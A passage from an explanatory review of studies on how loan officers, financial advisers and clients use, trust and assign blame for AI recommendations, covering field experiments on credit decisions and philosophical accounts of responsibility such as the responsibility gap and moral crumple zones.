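| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind the usual number of approvals that day | 41.1% | −0.70 |
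| Customer officer worked in a remote province | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Officer decided just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |

The first five features are signs of soft information. One officer wrote that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a house renovation, which was now finished. A model might treat the same debts as a warning.

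The next three involve officers' incentives. Officers may be lenient with people from their own province. They may also approve weak applications to keep up with colleagues, whose progress the company displayed in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. Finally, loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers to check that they aren't misrepresenting applicants, which is harder in remote areas.

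The researchers interpret the two time-related features as signs of fatigue. They interpret the borrower's other loans and the requests for documents as signs of algorithm aversion, because the AI should be better at complicated files and has already processed the documents. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". But an officer who asks for a shop's tax return may be checking the figures, and that check would have exposed the clerk's typing error. The link between document requests and lower profit was also no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the other features.

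### When default rates began to count

Before 1 July 2024, the company did not explicitly consider loan quality when it evaluated officers. It then began giving equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's loans from the previous 12 months. Several of the patterns changed after that.

| Feature of the loan | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
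|---|---|---|
| Family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Business prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Same province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Remote customer officer | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Behind on approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Loans from other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Busiest hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

An officer who did a favor for someone from home could now lose pay if the borrower defaulted, which may be why the same-province effect shrank. The officers also seem to have made better use of what they learned in interviews. But the number of approvals still made up half the evaluation, and falling behind was now linked to even worse decisions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra care also made the work more tiring.

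The new policy may not have caused all of this. It applied to every officer at once, so there was no comparison group. Around the same time, the company separated its lending department from the department that brings in applications. The sample also excludes loans with drawings that were not yet due, so its later loans probably include a larger share that borrowers repaid quickly.

### What would the AI's terms have earned?

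The company knows what it earned on the officers' terms, but the profit on the AI's terms is an estimate. In an example from the paper, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company made 5,933 yuan. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn only half as much under the AI's terms. The company would then have earned 3,491 yuan, so they credit the officer with a gain of 2,442.

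But the AI's limit would also have allowed the borrower to draw the full 100,000 yuan. If the borrower had done so, the company would have made 6,982 yuan on the AI's terms, and the officer's lower rate cost it 1,049 yuan. The researchers think it unrealistic that people would borrow the same amount whatever their limit. In their data, each extra yuan of credit is associated with about 0.90 yuan of extra borrowing. When they tested this alternative, all 12 patterns kept the same direction, but only six remained statistically significant.

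Liu, discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, points out a more serious problem, which is that the estimate assumes a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. Suppose an officer doubles a shop's loan and the shop can't keep up the larger repayments. The calculation assumes the shop would have failed to repay the smaller loan too, which hides part of the officer's mistake. Chen and colleagues found broadly similar patterns when they looked only at the 15,513 loans that did not default, but that check can't show how many defaults the officers caused.

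The estimate also can't show whether officers were right to override the AI's refusals. For those loans, the researchers assume the company would have lent the AI's suggested amount to someone else, at the previous month's average rate and with the same repayment record. Overriding a refusal was linked to a contribution 1.75 points higher, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the loan's amount, rate and term. Much of the apparent benefit of these overrides may therefore come from comparing a large loan with a small one.

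The data exclude rejected applications, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping them. According to Chen and colleagues, officers rarely reject an application that the AI has approved, so in most of the missing cases the AI had also recommended rejection. Liu would consider the gap a minor concern if officers rejected fewer than 5% of the applications that the AI approved, but not if they rejected 20% or 30%. The gap probably makes soft information look more useful than it is. An officer may approve one loan after hearing about supportive daughters and refuse another after hearing about a family quarrel, but only the approved loan enters the data.

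All of these patterns are associations, and officers may write longer and more favorable notes about borrowers who were good risks anyway. The 12 features, together with the month, the industry and the individual officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions. The average gain of 0.21% is small and depends on the assumptions behind the AI's estimated profit, so there is only weak evidence that these officers improved on the AI overall. There is stronger evidence that personal ties and approval targets made their decisions worse, because those patterns held up in most of the researchers' checks.

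### When an explanation contradicts itself

Field experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers control what people see. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together. The evaluators saw either limited or rich information, with or without the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of the algorithm or the evaluators alone, though the size of the benefit differed across the four conditions.

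In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explained that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so the improvement came from a fairly small number of corrections. Seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree with it, though they did not disagree much more often. A manager who tracked only how often evaluators overrode the algorithm would have missed most of this improvement.

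Disagreements were most useful when the algorithm seemed to contradict itself, meaning that the factors it highlighted did not fit together or did not fit the case. For example, it might recommend refusing a shop a loan but list low debts and ten years of punctual repayment as the main factors. An evaluator can tell that something is wrong without independently estimating the risk. But disagreements that arose because people and the algorithm judged applications differently did not improve the results, and too much disagreement made them worse.

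This signal would not have helped with the mistyped revenue, because an explanation based on a wrong number can still be consistent.

The researchers counted wrong approvals, where the borrower later defaults, and wrong refusals, where the applicant would have repaid. According to Lu, collaboration reduced wrong refusals without significantly increasing wrong approvals. This is good for applicants, but whether it benefits the lender depends on how much each kind of error costs.

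Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, tested a similar combination of information and explanations at a large Asian microloan company. People did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only a large amount of information or only the machine's explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone. The researchers conclude that the combination led people to reconsider their judgments and connect details they had overlooked. The combination also narrowed gender gaps in their decisions.

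Lu and Zhang found fewer defaults, while the main gain in *The Power of Disagreement* was fewer wrong refusals. The two papers share two authors and a similar design, so they shouldn't count as fully independent confirmations. Lu and Zhang's result suggests that a bank that adds explanations but takes away the rest of the file may gain little.

People can also bring their own prejudices into a decision. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, studied repeat applications on a microlending platform and found that evaluators favored women, partly from personal preference and partly from beliefs about who would repay.

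### A slider for 428 lenders

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether lenders make better decisions when they have more freedom to depart from a model. The lenders were 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on trade credit, which lets the buyer pay later. All of them used credit scores and recommended credit limits from the company Credit2B, whose model predicts whether a customer will pay on time. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

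In November 2018 the researchers randomly gave about half the lenders an on-screen slider, initially set to the model's recommended limit. These lenders could move it up or down and were instructed to use it to add their expertise and private information. The other lenders saw only the recommended limit.

Credit2B did not save the slider movements, so the researchers inferred them from how much credit each lender gave. Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the model's recommendations by 18% more than lenders without it. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more overall.

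Over the next three months, their customers' payment behavior and credit scores improved more than those of the other lenders' customers. The benefit appeared only among private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no clear difference for public companies or for private companies that used Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Personal knowledge seems to have helped only with customers the model had very little information about.

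When several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks than those without it. But their sales orders from these customers also grew more. A seller may reasonably accept some late payments in return for more business, so a study that counted only late payments would have recorded these decisions as mistakes.

The experiment compares lenders who had more freedom to depart from the model's recommendation with lenders who had less, so it doesn't compare people with the model alone. Even lenders without the slider could depart from the recommendation to some extent, and the actual credit differed from the recommended limit by an average of 62% across the sample. Three months is also too short to show what happened to the riskier customers later.

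### Two million car-loan applications

In the largest of these experiments, people did worse than the machine. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a big American car lender that introduced automated decisions in 2013. The company randomly assigned each of about 2 million applications to either the machine or a human underwriter, who decided on the loan and its terms. About 140,000 became loans.

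The machine's loans earned an average profit of 29.1% of the amount invested, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. The default rate on the machine's loans was 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) lower. Their interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the lender's gain probably came from charging borrowers more.

Jansen and colleagues explain that the machine simply put risk factors such as income and credit score into a regression equation, while the underwriters used written guidelines to sort the same kind of information into risk tiers. The two performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse than the machine on complex ones, such as loans to people with low credit scores and high debts.

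The underwriters' incentives were part of the problem. The lender bids against others for loans from car dealers, and a low interest rate helps it win. For high-risk borrowers, company rules required a higher rate when a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. The underwriters' loans clustered just below that limit, where they could still offer a competitive rate. Three years later, the default rate on the machine's loans in that range was 8 percentage points (38%) lower than on the underwriters' loans.

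Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, notes that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay linked to their loans' performance. Indarte also suggests that complex loans may be easier to manipulate, in which case the poor results on those loans would be weaker evidence about the underwriters' ability. The data cover only loans that the lender made, so they can't be used to confirm that the applications sent to people and to the machine were alike.

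The experiment shows that people who decide alone can do worse than a simple equation. No underwriter saw the machine's decision, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people review a recommendation.

### Why the results differ

The studies make different comparisons and measure success in different ways.

| Study | Comparison | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Officer's terms and the AI's terms for the same loan | Profit, partly estimated |
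| Wang and colleagues | People working with an algorithm, and each alone | Fewer wrong approvals and refusals |
| Lu and Zhang | People working with a machine, and the machine alone | Lower default rate |
| Costello and colleagues | Lenders with more and less freedom to adjust credit | Payment behavior, credit scores and sales |
| Jansen and colleagues | Underwriters alone and a machine alone | Profit and default rate |

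Differences in what people knew explain much of the disagreement. The Chinese officers could question the applicant for half an hour, and the trade creditors dealt with their customers regularly. The car-loan underwriters mostly had the same facts as the equation and had to process them by hand. Liu (2020) found the same weakness in small-business lending, where a machine-learning model used recorded data substantially better than loan officers did. The officers considered too little of the data and overreacted to accounting figures that stood out.

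Loan officers' advantage from knowing borrowers personally may shrink as models get more data. If a bank starts recording family support in a standard format, its model can use that information too. An officer would still be better placed to judge whether relatives mean what they say.

People also responded to what their employers rewarded. Underwriters were paid per contract, so they had a reason to win loans, and the screen in the meeting room gave officers a reason to approve them. An officer can learn something useful in an interview and still ignore it to meet a target, which may explain why soft information became more valuable at the Chinese lender once default rates affected evaluations.

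Whether loan officers appear to improve on the AI's recommendations can depend on which errors the bank counts. Suppose a bank follows its AI and makes 100 loans, five of which default. Its officers then approve loans to 20 shops that the AI recommended refusing, and two of those default. The default rate rises from 5% to 5.8%, so a manager who looks only at defaults will conclude that the overrides did harm. But the overrides also gave loans to 18 shops that can repay them.

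If each good loan earns 13,000 yuan and each default costs 60,000, the overrides earn the bank 114,000 yuan. If each default costs 120,000, the bank loses 6,000. Neither figure accounts for shops that the AI recommended approving and an officer refused, because the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid.

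## How advice and trust reach the client

A loan officer decides whether the bank lends, but a financial adviser only makes a recommendation, which the client can ignore. The adviser judges the AI, much as a loan officer does, and the client then judges the adviser.

Clients seldom have much evidence about whether financial advice is sound. Suppose an adviser recommends a bond fund that an AI system picked. The client probably hasn't seen the AI's output and couldn't tell whether its method was sound. The fund's results may not help either, because a good fund can lose money for a year and a bad one can make some. The client can more easily judge whether the adviser seems competent and honest. If the adviser misses a mistake by the AI, it reaches the client through someone they trust.

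Clients know their own plans, so an adviser who reads their questionnaire answers back to them can catch a misread question before it affects the advice.

Clients also give AI advice considerable weight when no adviser is involved. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products. They then showed each person either an aggressive or a cautious AI-generated portfolio and let them revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations ended up in people's final portfolios. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on the return they could expect for that risk.

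If an AI system misread a questionnaire and recommended putting 30 percentage points too much into high-risk products, clients who responded like those in this experiment would put in about 11 points too much. That excess could be larger if the recommendation carried an adviser's name.

### Three labels at a German savings bank

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested how a banker's involvement affected customers of a large German savings bank, which in 2021 was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers used real past loans, so they knew which borrowers had defaulted. They trained an AI system on about a million loans to predict default from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. Its predictions were correct about 73% of the time.

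Next, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans. They rated the risk on a seven-point scale and recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating and could revise both answers. Their recommendations matched the AI's in about 58% of cases before they saw its rating and 70% afterwards. The bankers' final advice was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23).

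The researchers chose ten loans to show to customers. For each one, they used the advice that bankers had most often given after seeing the AI's rating. This advice differed from the AI's recommendation on two loans. The bankers correctly recommended one that the AI had advised against, but wrongly advised against one that the AI had rightly recommended. Both sets of advice were right about seven of the ten loans.

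The analysis covers 130 customers of two branches. For each of ten loans, they had 100 euros to invest or keep. They decided on all ten loans, received advice and then decided again. Some customers, chosen by lottery, were paid the result of one decision. The researchers randomly assigned each customer one of three labels for the advice.

| Label | Actual source of the advice | What the description told customers |
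|---|---|---|
| AI | The AI alone | The AI had identified 70% of defaulters in a test |
| Banker with AI | Bankers who had seen the AI's rating | The same test result, and that the banker had the final say and no incentive to mislead them |
| Banker | The same as for "banker with AI" | The banker had used experience and had no incentive to mislead them |

Customers with the "banker" label had no reason to ask about the AI's mistakes, because they didn't know that an AI had been involved.

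The researchers counted customers as taking the advice if their final decision matched it. This includes customers whose initial decision already matched the advice, so the main analysis adjusts for initial decisions.

On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave the same advice, 79.2% of decisions matched it under the "banker with AI" label and 68.3% under the "AI" label. Across all ten loans, after adjustments, the banker's involvement raised the share of decisions that matched the advice by 15.5 percentage points. The increase was 21.3 points for loans the adviser rated as riskier than moderate. For the other loans it was 9.4 points, which could be due to chance. The margins of error for these two estimates overlap, so the field experiment provides only moderate evidence that a banker's involvement matters more for risky investments.

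### Comfort and expected accuracy

Customers followed "banker with AI" advice no more than "banker" advice, and if anything slightly less. This is evidence against the explanation that they followed the banker because they expected a banker and an AI together to make better predictions than an AI alone.

Yang and colleagues also ran an online experiment with the same ten loans and analysed the answers of 87 people. This time everyone received the same advice and was told it was right about 70% of the time. The researchers also dropped the reassurance about the banker's incentives, which could have influenced customers in the field experiment. People still followed the advice 7.1 percentage points more often when it came from a banker who had used AI.

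Before they learned who their adviser was, these people estimated that an AI would be right 69% of the time, a banker 65%, and a banker with AI 76%. These estimates did not clearly predict how often they followed the advice.

The researchers attribute the banker's influence mainly to emotional trust, measured by how comfortable and content people felt about relying on their adviser. The banker's involvement raised emotional trust more among people who had been unsure of their initial decisions, and people with more emotional trust followed the advice more often. Among those who had been especially unsure, this gain in trust accounted for an increase of about 4 percentage points in how often they followed the advice (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.6). The researchers found no similar pattern for people's views of the adviser's competence.

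The evidence for emotional trust is weaker than the evidence that expected accuracy wasn't the main reason. People rated their feelings after making their decisions, so some may have felt comfortable because they had already followed the advice. Accounting for emotional trust also reduced the banker's effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, leaving most of it unexplained.

Advice can also seem expert because of how it is written. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 American adults personal finance advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. The facts and the recommendation stayed the same, while the label was correct, missing or wrong. The style affected people's judgments more broadly than the label did, and people preferred the planner's style even without a label.

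The researchers wrote the planner's versions by hand and measured what people said they would do, not what they did with their money. But software can imitate a planner's style too, so a client may find advice reassuring even if no planner has checked it.

### When persuasion helps the client

Yang and colleagues found that payoffs were 44.92% higher under the "banker with AI" label than under the "AI" label. They compared the logarithms of the payoffs, so this does not mean that customers earned 45% more euros. On a logarithmic scale, avoiding a total loss of 100 euros counts more than five times as much as making the largest available profit, 131 euros. If the whole improvement came from avoiding total losses, it would mean about 8 fewer losses per 100 decisions, or an average gain of about 8 euros per decision.

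Across all three groups, the average payoff fell from 115.15 to 110.82 euros per loan after customers received advice. One reason is that both the AI and the bankers advised against the most profitable loan. Under the study's payoff formula, a customer who followed all of the bankers' advice would have averaged about 111 euros, and one who followed all of the AI's advice about 107.

The advice was better at preventing losses than at making money. It steered customers away from two of the three loans that defaulted, so following it helped people who most wanted to avoid losing their whole stake. The AI and the bankers gave identical advice on four loans, and it was correct every time. The simplest comparison between the labels therefore shows only that a banker's involvement led people to follow good advice more often.

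The same influence can do harm when the advice is wrong. Suppose an AI system recommends a property fund to 1,000 clients who each have 10,000 euros in cash, and 600 of them invest if the recommendation comes from the AI alone, but 750 invest if an adviser passes it on.

- If the advice is right and the fund gains 8%, the extra 150 clients gain 120,000 euros between them.
- If the AI has misread the fund's debts and the fund loses 20%, the same 150 clients lose 300,000 euros.

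With these gains and losses, the adviser's influence benefits clients on average only if the advice is right more than about 71% of the time.

An adviser can offset this risk by catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI makes 100 wrong recommendations, each to a different client. If the clients receive them directly, 60 follow them. If an adviser catches 10 and passes on the other 90, about 68 clients follow those, so more clients act on a mistake even though the adviser has improved the advice. At these rates, the adviser has to catch more than 20 errors to bring the number of clients who act on wrong advice below 60. This calculation leaves out any good recommendations that the adviser spoils.

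### When the AI corrects the adviser

Customers at the savings bank never saw the AI and the banker correct each other. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied what happens when people do see a correction. The task was university course planning, not investing. The 157 online participants played students who, like many investment clients, couldn't check the adviser's guidance themselves.

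In half the versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser failed to notice. The adviser then found the problem by checking a rule book or asking an AI to check, or received an automatic warning from an AI monitoring the conversation. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

Participants who saw an error trusted the adviser less, even though someone had corrected it. Without AI, the adviser's average trust rating was 84.6 out of 100 when there was no error and 63.9 when there was one. When the adviser could ask an AI to check, the ratings were 83.3 and 67.3. Trust in the AI was not clearly higher among participants who had seen it correct an error than among those who had not.

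Correcting the adviser may still have affected trust in the AI, even though these results were not significant. Only 109 participants rated the AI, and the study had about a 73% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a small one. The AI was also always right and never indicated how confident it was, which left participants with little basis for judging it. The researchers measured trust and not blame, so we don't know whom participants would have blamed for a bad schedule.

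If investment clients react in the same way, advisers may lose trust when the AI catches their mistakes but keep it when nobody notices them. That gives advisers a reason to hide the AI's corrections. A client who never sees a correction may feel more confident, but also loses one of the few clues to how reliable the adviser is.

### Testing the effect where more is at risk

In a follow-up study, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (September 2026) replaced course planning with an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. They asked 166 online participants to watch a video of a technician performing the scan and imagine being the patient. In half of the versions, the technician made two errors, such as losing sight of the vein, and then corrected them with help from a reference book or an AI. Every scan was successful in the end. Neither study includes a financial setting, and the researchers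 name finance as a subject for future work.

The table shows how willing participants in the two studies were to use the adviser or technician again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| How the expert's work was checked | Course planning, no error | Course planning, error | Ultrasound, no error | Ultrasound, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert used a reference book | 6.36 | 4.39 | 4.59 | 4.07 |
| Expert asked the AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 4.67 | 4.26 |
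| AI checked automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 6.21 | 4.86 |

Across the two studies combined, errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, including willingness to use the expert again. Trust in the AI still showed no clear change.

The published averages imply that errors lowered trust in the course adviser by about 15 points on the 100-point scale, and trust in the technician in the medical study by about 7. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.083), but the results don't prove that the effect is the same in both settings. They also don't suggest that people lose more trust over errors when more is at stake.

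How the AI entered the process mattered more in medicine than in course planning. Participants rated the medical technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when the AI checked the scan automatically, 5.0 when the technician asked for the AI's help and 4.6 when there was no AI. In course planning, the three ratings were nearly equal. A few participants said that asking the AI suggested uncertainty, while an automatic check seemed like a safeguard. At the savings bank, a banker's involvement made AI advice more persuasive. Here, an automatic AI check made a person seem more expert, so an investment firm that advertises such checks might gain clients' confidence even if the checks catch very little.

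The follow-up is a weak test of whether higher stakes matter, because the two tasks differed in other ways. One involved an interactive planning session and the other a video of a medical procedure. Also, no participant faced a real loss. A client who discovers that they almost lost their savings through an adviser's mistake may react much more strongly than someone who spends 14 minutes imagining they are a patient.

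## Whom people blame when a decision goes wrong

Clients can lose trust in an adviser after a mistake without blaming the adviser for it. Researchers have defended versions of three views about mistakes that an AI system helped cause: that nobody may deserve the blame, that the person closest to the decision may get most of it anyway, and that several people may each be fully responsible.

### A gap in responsibility

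Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from two conditions for holding a person responsible. The person must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives based on them. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets both conditions. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for the results of using it. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

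A machine that keeps learning while people use it doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator changed its own settings after it was installed. It also learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. The manufacturer might be at fault for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but Matthias argues that holding anyone responsible for the wait would be unjust. The responsibility gap consists of cases like this, where a machine does harm and nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame.

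Much bank lending falls outside Matthias's responsibility gap, because he excludes cases in which an expert checks each result and takes responsibility for it. He reasons that nobody would need the machine if such experts were always available, though banks do have them and use AI to support them. But Matthias also points out that people can't supervise a machine that works too fast or has much more information than they do. When software blocks a payment within milliseconds, an investigator can't review the decision first. The AI at the Chinese small-business lender used so many variables that a loan officer could check only a few.

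In the shop loan, the clerk didn't know that two digits were swapped, and the officer didn't know that the revenue was wrong. A strict reading of the knowledge condition would excuse them both, but most people would still blame someone for not checking a figure that was easy to check. Ignorance leaves a responsibility gap only if the person had no reasonable way to find out about the error.

### The moral crumple zone

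*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person shields the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began. But less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page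 headline saying that human error was mainly to blame.

Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

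The rules for certifying autopilots also pushed blame toward the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the plane then crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Similarly, if a bank's model has passed all its tests and the bank's rules leave the decision to the officer, an audit of a bad loan may find no mistake except the officer's.

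People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish gives two reasons for the difference. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

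The shop loan shares features with both kinds of case. The default comes to light months later, without headlines, so the bank has time to trace the error to the clerk. But the officer could have found the error by opening the tax return, so people will find it easy to say afterward that he should have.

Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so these cases can't show how often it happens. Züger and colleagues raise the same worry about lending. They cite the legal scholar Crootof's criticism that people in this position get too little training for the role and too little explanation of it.

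### Several people, each fully responsible

The responsibility gap and the crumple zone both suggest that too few people answer for the harm. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI instead leaves us with too many responsible people, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with them all.

Kiener's argument is about answerability. A person is answerable when others can reasonably ask them to explain and justify what they did. He proposes that people are answerable for a harm, even if they did nothing wrong, when they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, even if it is only that he did his best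 and failed.

Adding more people doesn't reduce each person's responsibility. Kiener quotes the philosopher Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Suppose the clerk had a duty to copy the revenue correctly, the officer had a duty to review the application, and the bank made the bad loan only because both failed. Under Kiener's account, each must answer for the whole loan. The same goes for a developer who contributed to the bad loan and had a duty to guard against such errors.

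Whether some people are more responsible than others depends partly on the theory of causation. Under some theories, a person is more responsible if their mistake could have caused the harm by itself than if it could have done so only in combination with something else. Under others, a person who made such a mistake is less responsible if a second mistake would have caused the harm anyway. Kiener thinks these differences may affect how strongly someone is obliged to answer, but not whether they are answerable.

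Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't recognise this kind of answerability without fault as genuine moral responsibility. Being answerable in this sense is also weaker than being to blame, so he and Matthias may disagree less than they seem to. After a bad loan, for example, five people could owe the shop owner an explanation even though nobody is to blame.

### Four experiments on bank loans

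In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 online participants to imagine a mistake by a two-member loan team at a bank. The team consisted of a person and either a human colleague or an AI system. Some participants imagined that they were the person, while others judged someone else. In the scenario, an audit found the team responsible but didn't identify which member had made the mistake.

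Participants then divided responsibility using a slider with one team member at each end. In the table, 0 means the partner is fully responsible, 50 means an even split, and 100 means the person is fully responsible.

| Study | Participants | Mistake | Person judged | Score with a colleague | Score with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 40.81 | 47.81 | 7.00 |
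| 2, serious harm | 602 in all of Study 2 | Falsified finances and unaffordable loans | Another employee | 51.42 | 64.59 | 13.17 |
| 2, minor harm | | Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 53.83 | 64.96 | 11.13 |
| 3 | 296 | Unaffordable loans | Participant | 48.49 | 58.85 | 10.36 |
| 4, other person | 601 in all of Study 4 | Discriminatory lending | Another employee | 55.08 | 64.10 | 9.02 |
| 4, self | | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 45.30 | 55.64 | 10.34 |

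The person got a larger share in every comparison when the partner was an AI. The seriousness of the harm made no clear difference.

For the serious mistake in Study 2, the paper gives an average of 64.59 in its text and 65.59 in a table. The first is almost certainly right, because it makes the average gap for the two kinds of mistake 12.15 points, the overall effect the paper reports. With 65.59, the gap would be 12.65. The paper's effect size for this comparison (d = 0.71) also fits 64.59.

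In Study 1, participants who imagined an AI partner assigned themselves an average of 47.81 out of 100 points of responsibility and the AI 52.19. With about 150 people in each group, these averages are too close to 50 to rule out an even split. Participants who imagined a human colleague assigned the colleague about 59 points. The AI partner therefore seems to have removed people's tendency to favor themselves, but it didn't lead them to take most of the responsibility. Responses also varied more for the AI, with a standard deviation of 33 points compared with 24 for the colleague, so some people must have blamed mostly themselves and others mostly the AI.

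In Studies 3 and 4, people with an AI partner gave themselves more than half of the blame, but they blamed themselves less than they blamed others. In Study 4, participants gave themselves 55.64 points and an employee called Jo, in the same position, 64.10.

### Why the person gets a larger share

Nyilasy and colleagues think people see the human as having more autonomy, meaning more freedom to decide how to do the work. In Study 2 they asked which team member had more independence, choice and say. The person's score on this scale was about 18 points higher with an AI partner than with a colleague. Each extra point of autonomy went with 0.30 points more responsibility, so autonomy could account for about 5.3 points, or 44%, of the 12.15-point effect.

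The researchers didn't vary autonomy, and they asked about it after participants had assigned responsibility. Some participants may have justified the answer they had just given by describing the human as freer. More than half of the effect also remained when the analysis accounted for autonomy.

Two other explanations had less support. Study 3 tested whether working with AI threatens people's self-worth and leads them to take more responsibility for mistakes to compensate. People with an AI partner didn't feel clearly more threatened, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. In Study 4, participants rated the AI as less capable of things such as planning and telling right from wrong, but these ratings didn't predict how much responsibility they assigned.

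*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) reports an experiment that offers some indirect support for the autonomy explanation. Participants read about an oil spill in which one company had made the decisions about a faulty rig and another had installed it. They held the company that made the decisions more responsible.

People who assume that a human had more freedom than an AI may unintentionally create moral crumple zones, in which a person is blamed for a decision they had little control over. The loan scenarios didn't say who had the final word or what the person could see, so participants filled in those details themselves. Their assumptions would be accurate at many banks, but not for a loan officer who has four minutes per file and can't see the applicant's tax return.

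### What the slider can't show

The slider made participants divide a fixed amount of responsibility between the two team members, a view of responsibility that Zimmerman rejected. Participants couldn't say that both members were fully responsible, or that neither was, and they couldn't blame the manager who set up the team or the company that supplied the AI.

The slider also can't show whether people blame the person more or the partner less. Suppose people rated each team member separately from 0 to 100 and gave both the person and a human colleague 60. With an AI partner, they still give the person 60 but give the AI only 40. On the slider, the person's share would rise from 50 to 60, although nobody blames the person more than before.

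The score in Study 2 averaged the answers to three questions: whom the outcome depended on, who was most responsible and who should take most of the punishment. It is hard to punish an AI system, so the last question may have pushed the average toward the person. Study 1 had only one question, which didn't mention punishment, and found the smallest gap, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

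The researchers didn't preregister the studies, so they didn't publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. This matters most for Study 1, where the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.036) and became weaker in a check that accounted for the order of the slider's labels (p = 0.058). The effects in the other three studies were probably too strong to result from choosing analyses after seeing the data. The researchers also shared their data and code.

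Nyilasy and colleagues also go too far in calling a 50–50 split the right answer and saying the scenario made it clear that participants had done nothing wrong. Participants read that an audit had found their team responsible, which doesn't settle whether they were at fault themselves. Someone who assumes that a bank employee should monitor the AI has a sensible reason to give the employee more than half of the blame.

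The participants also had nothing at stake. A real loan officer whose job is at risk might be much less willing to share the blame with a machine, or much more eager to put all the blame on it.

### Why other studies find more blame for AI

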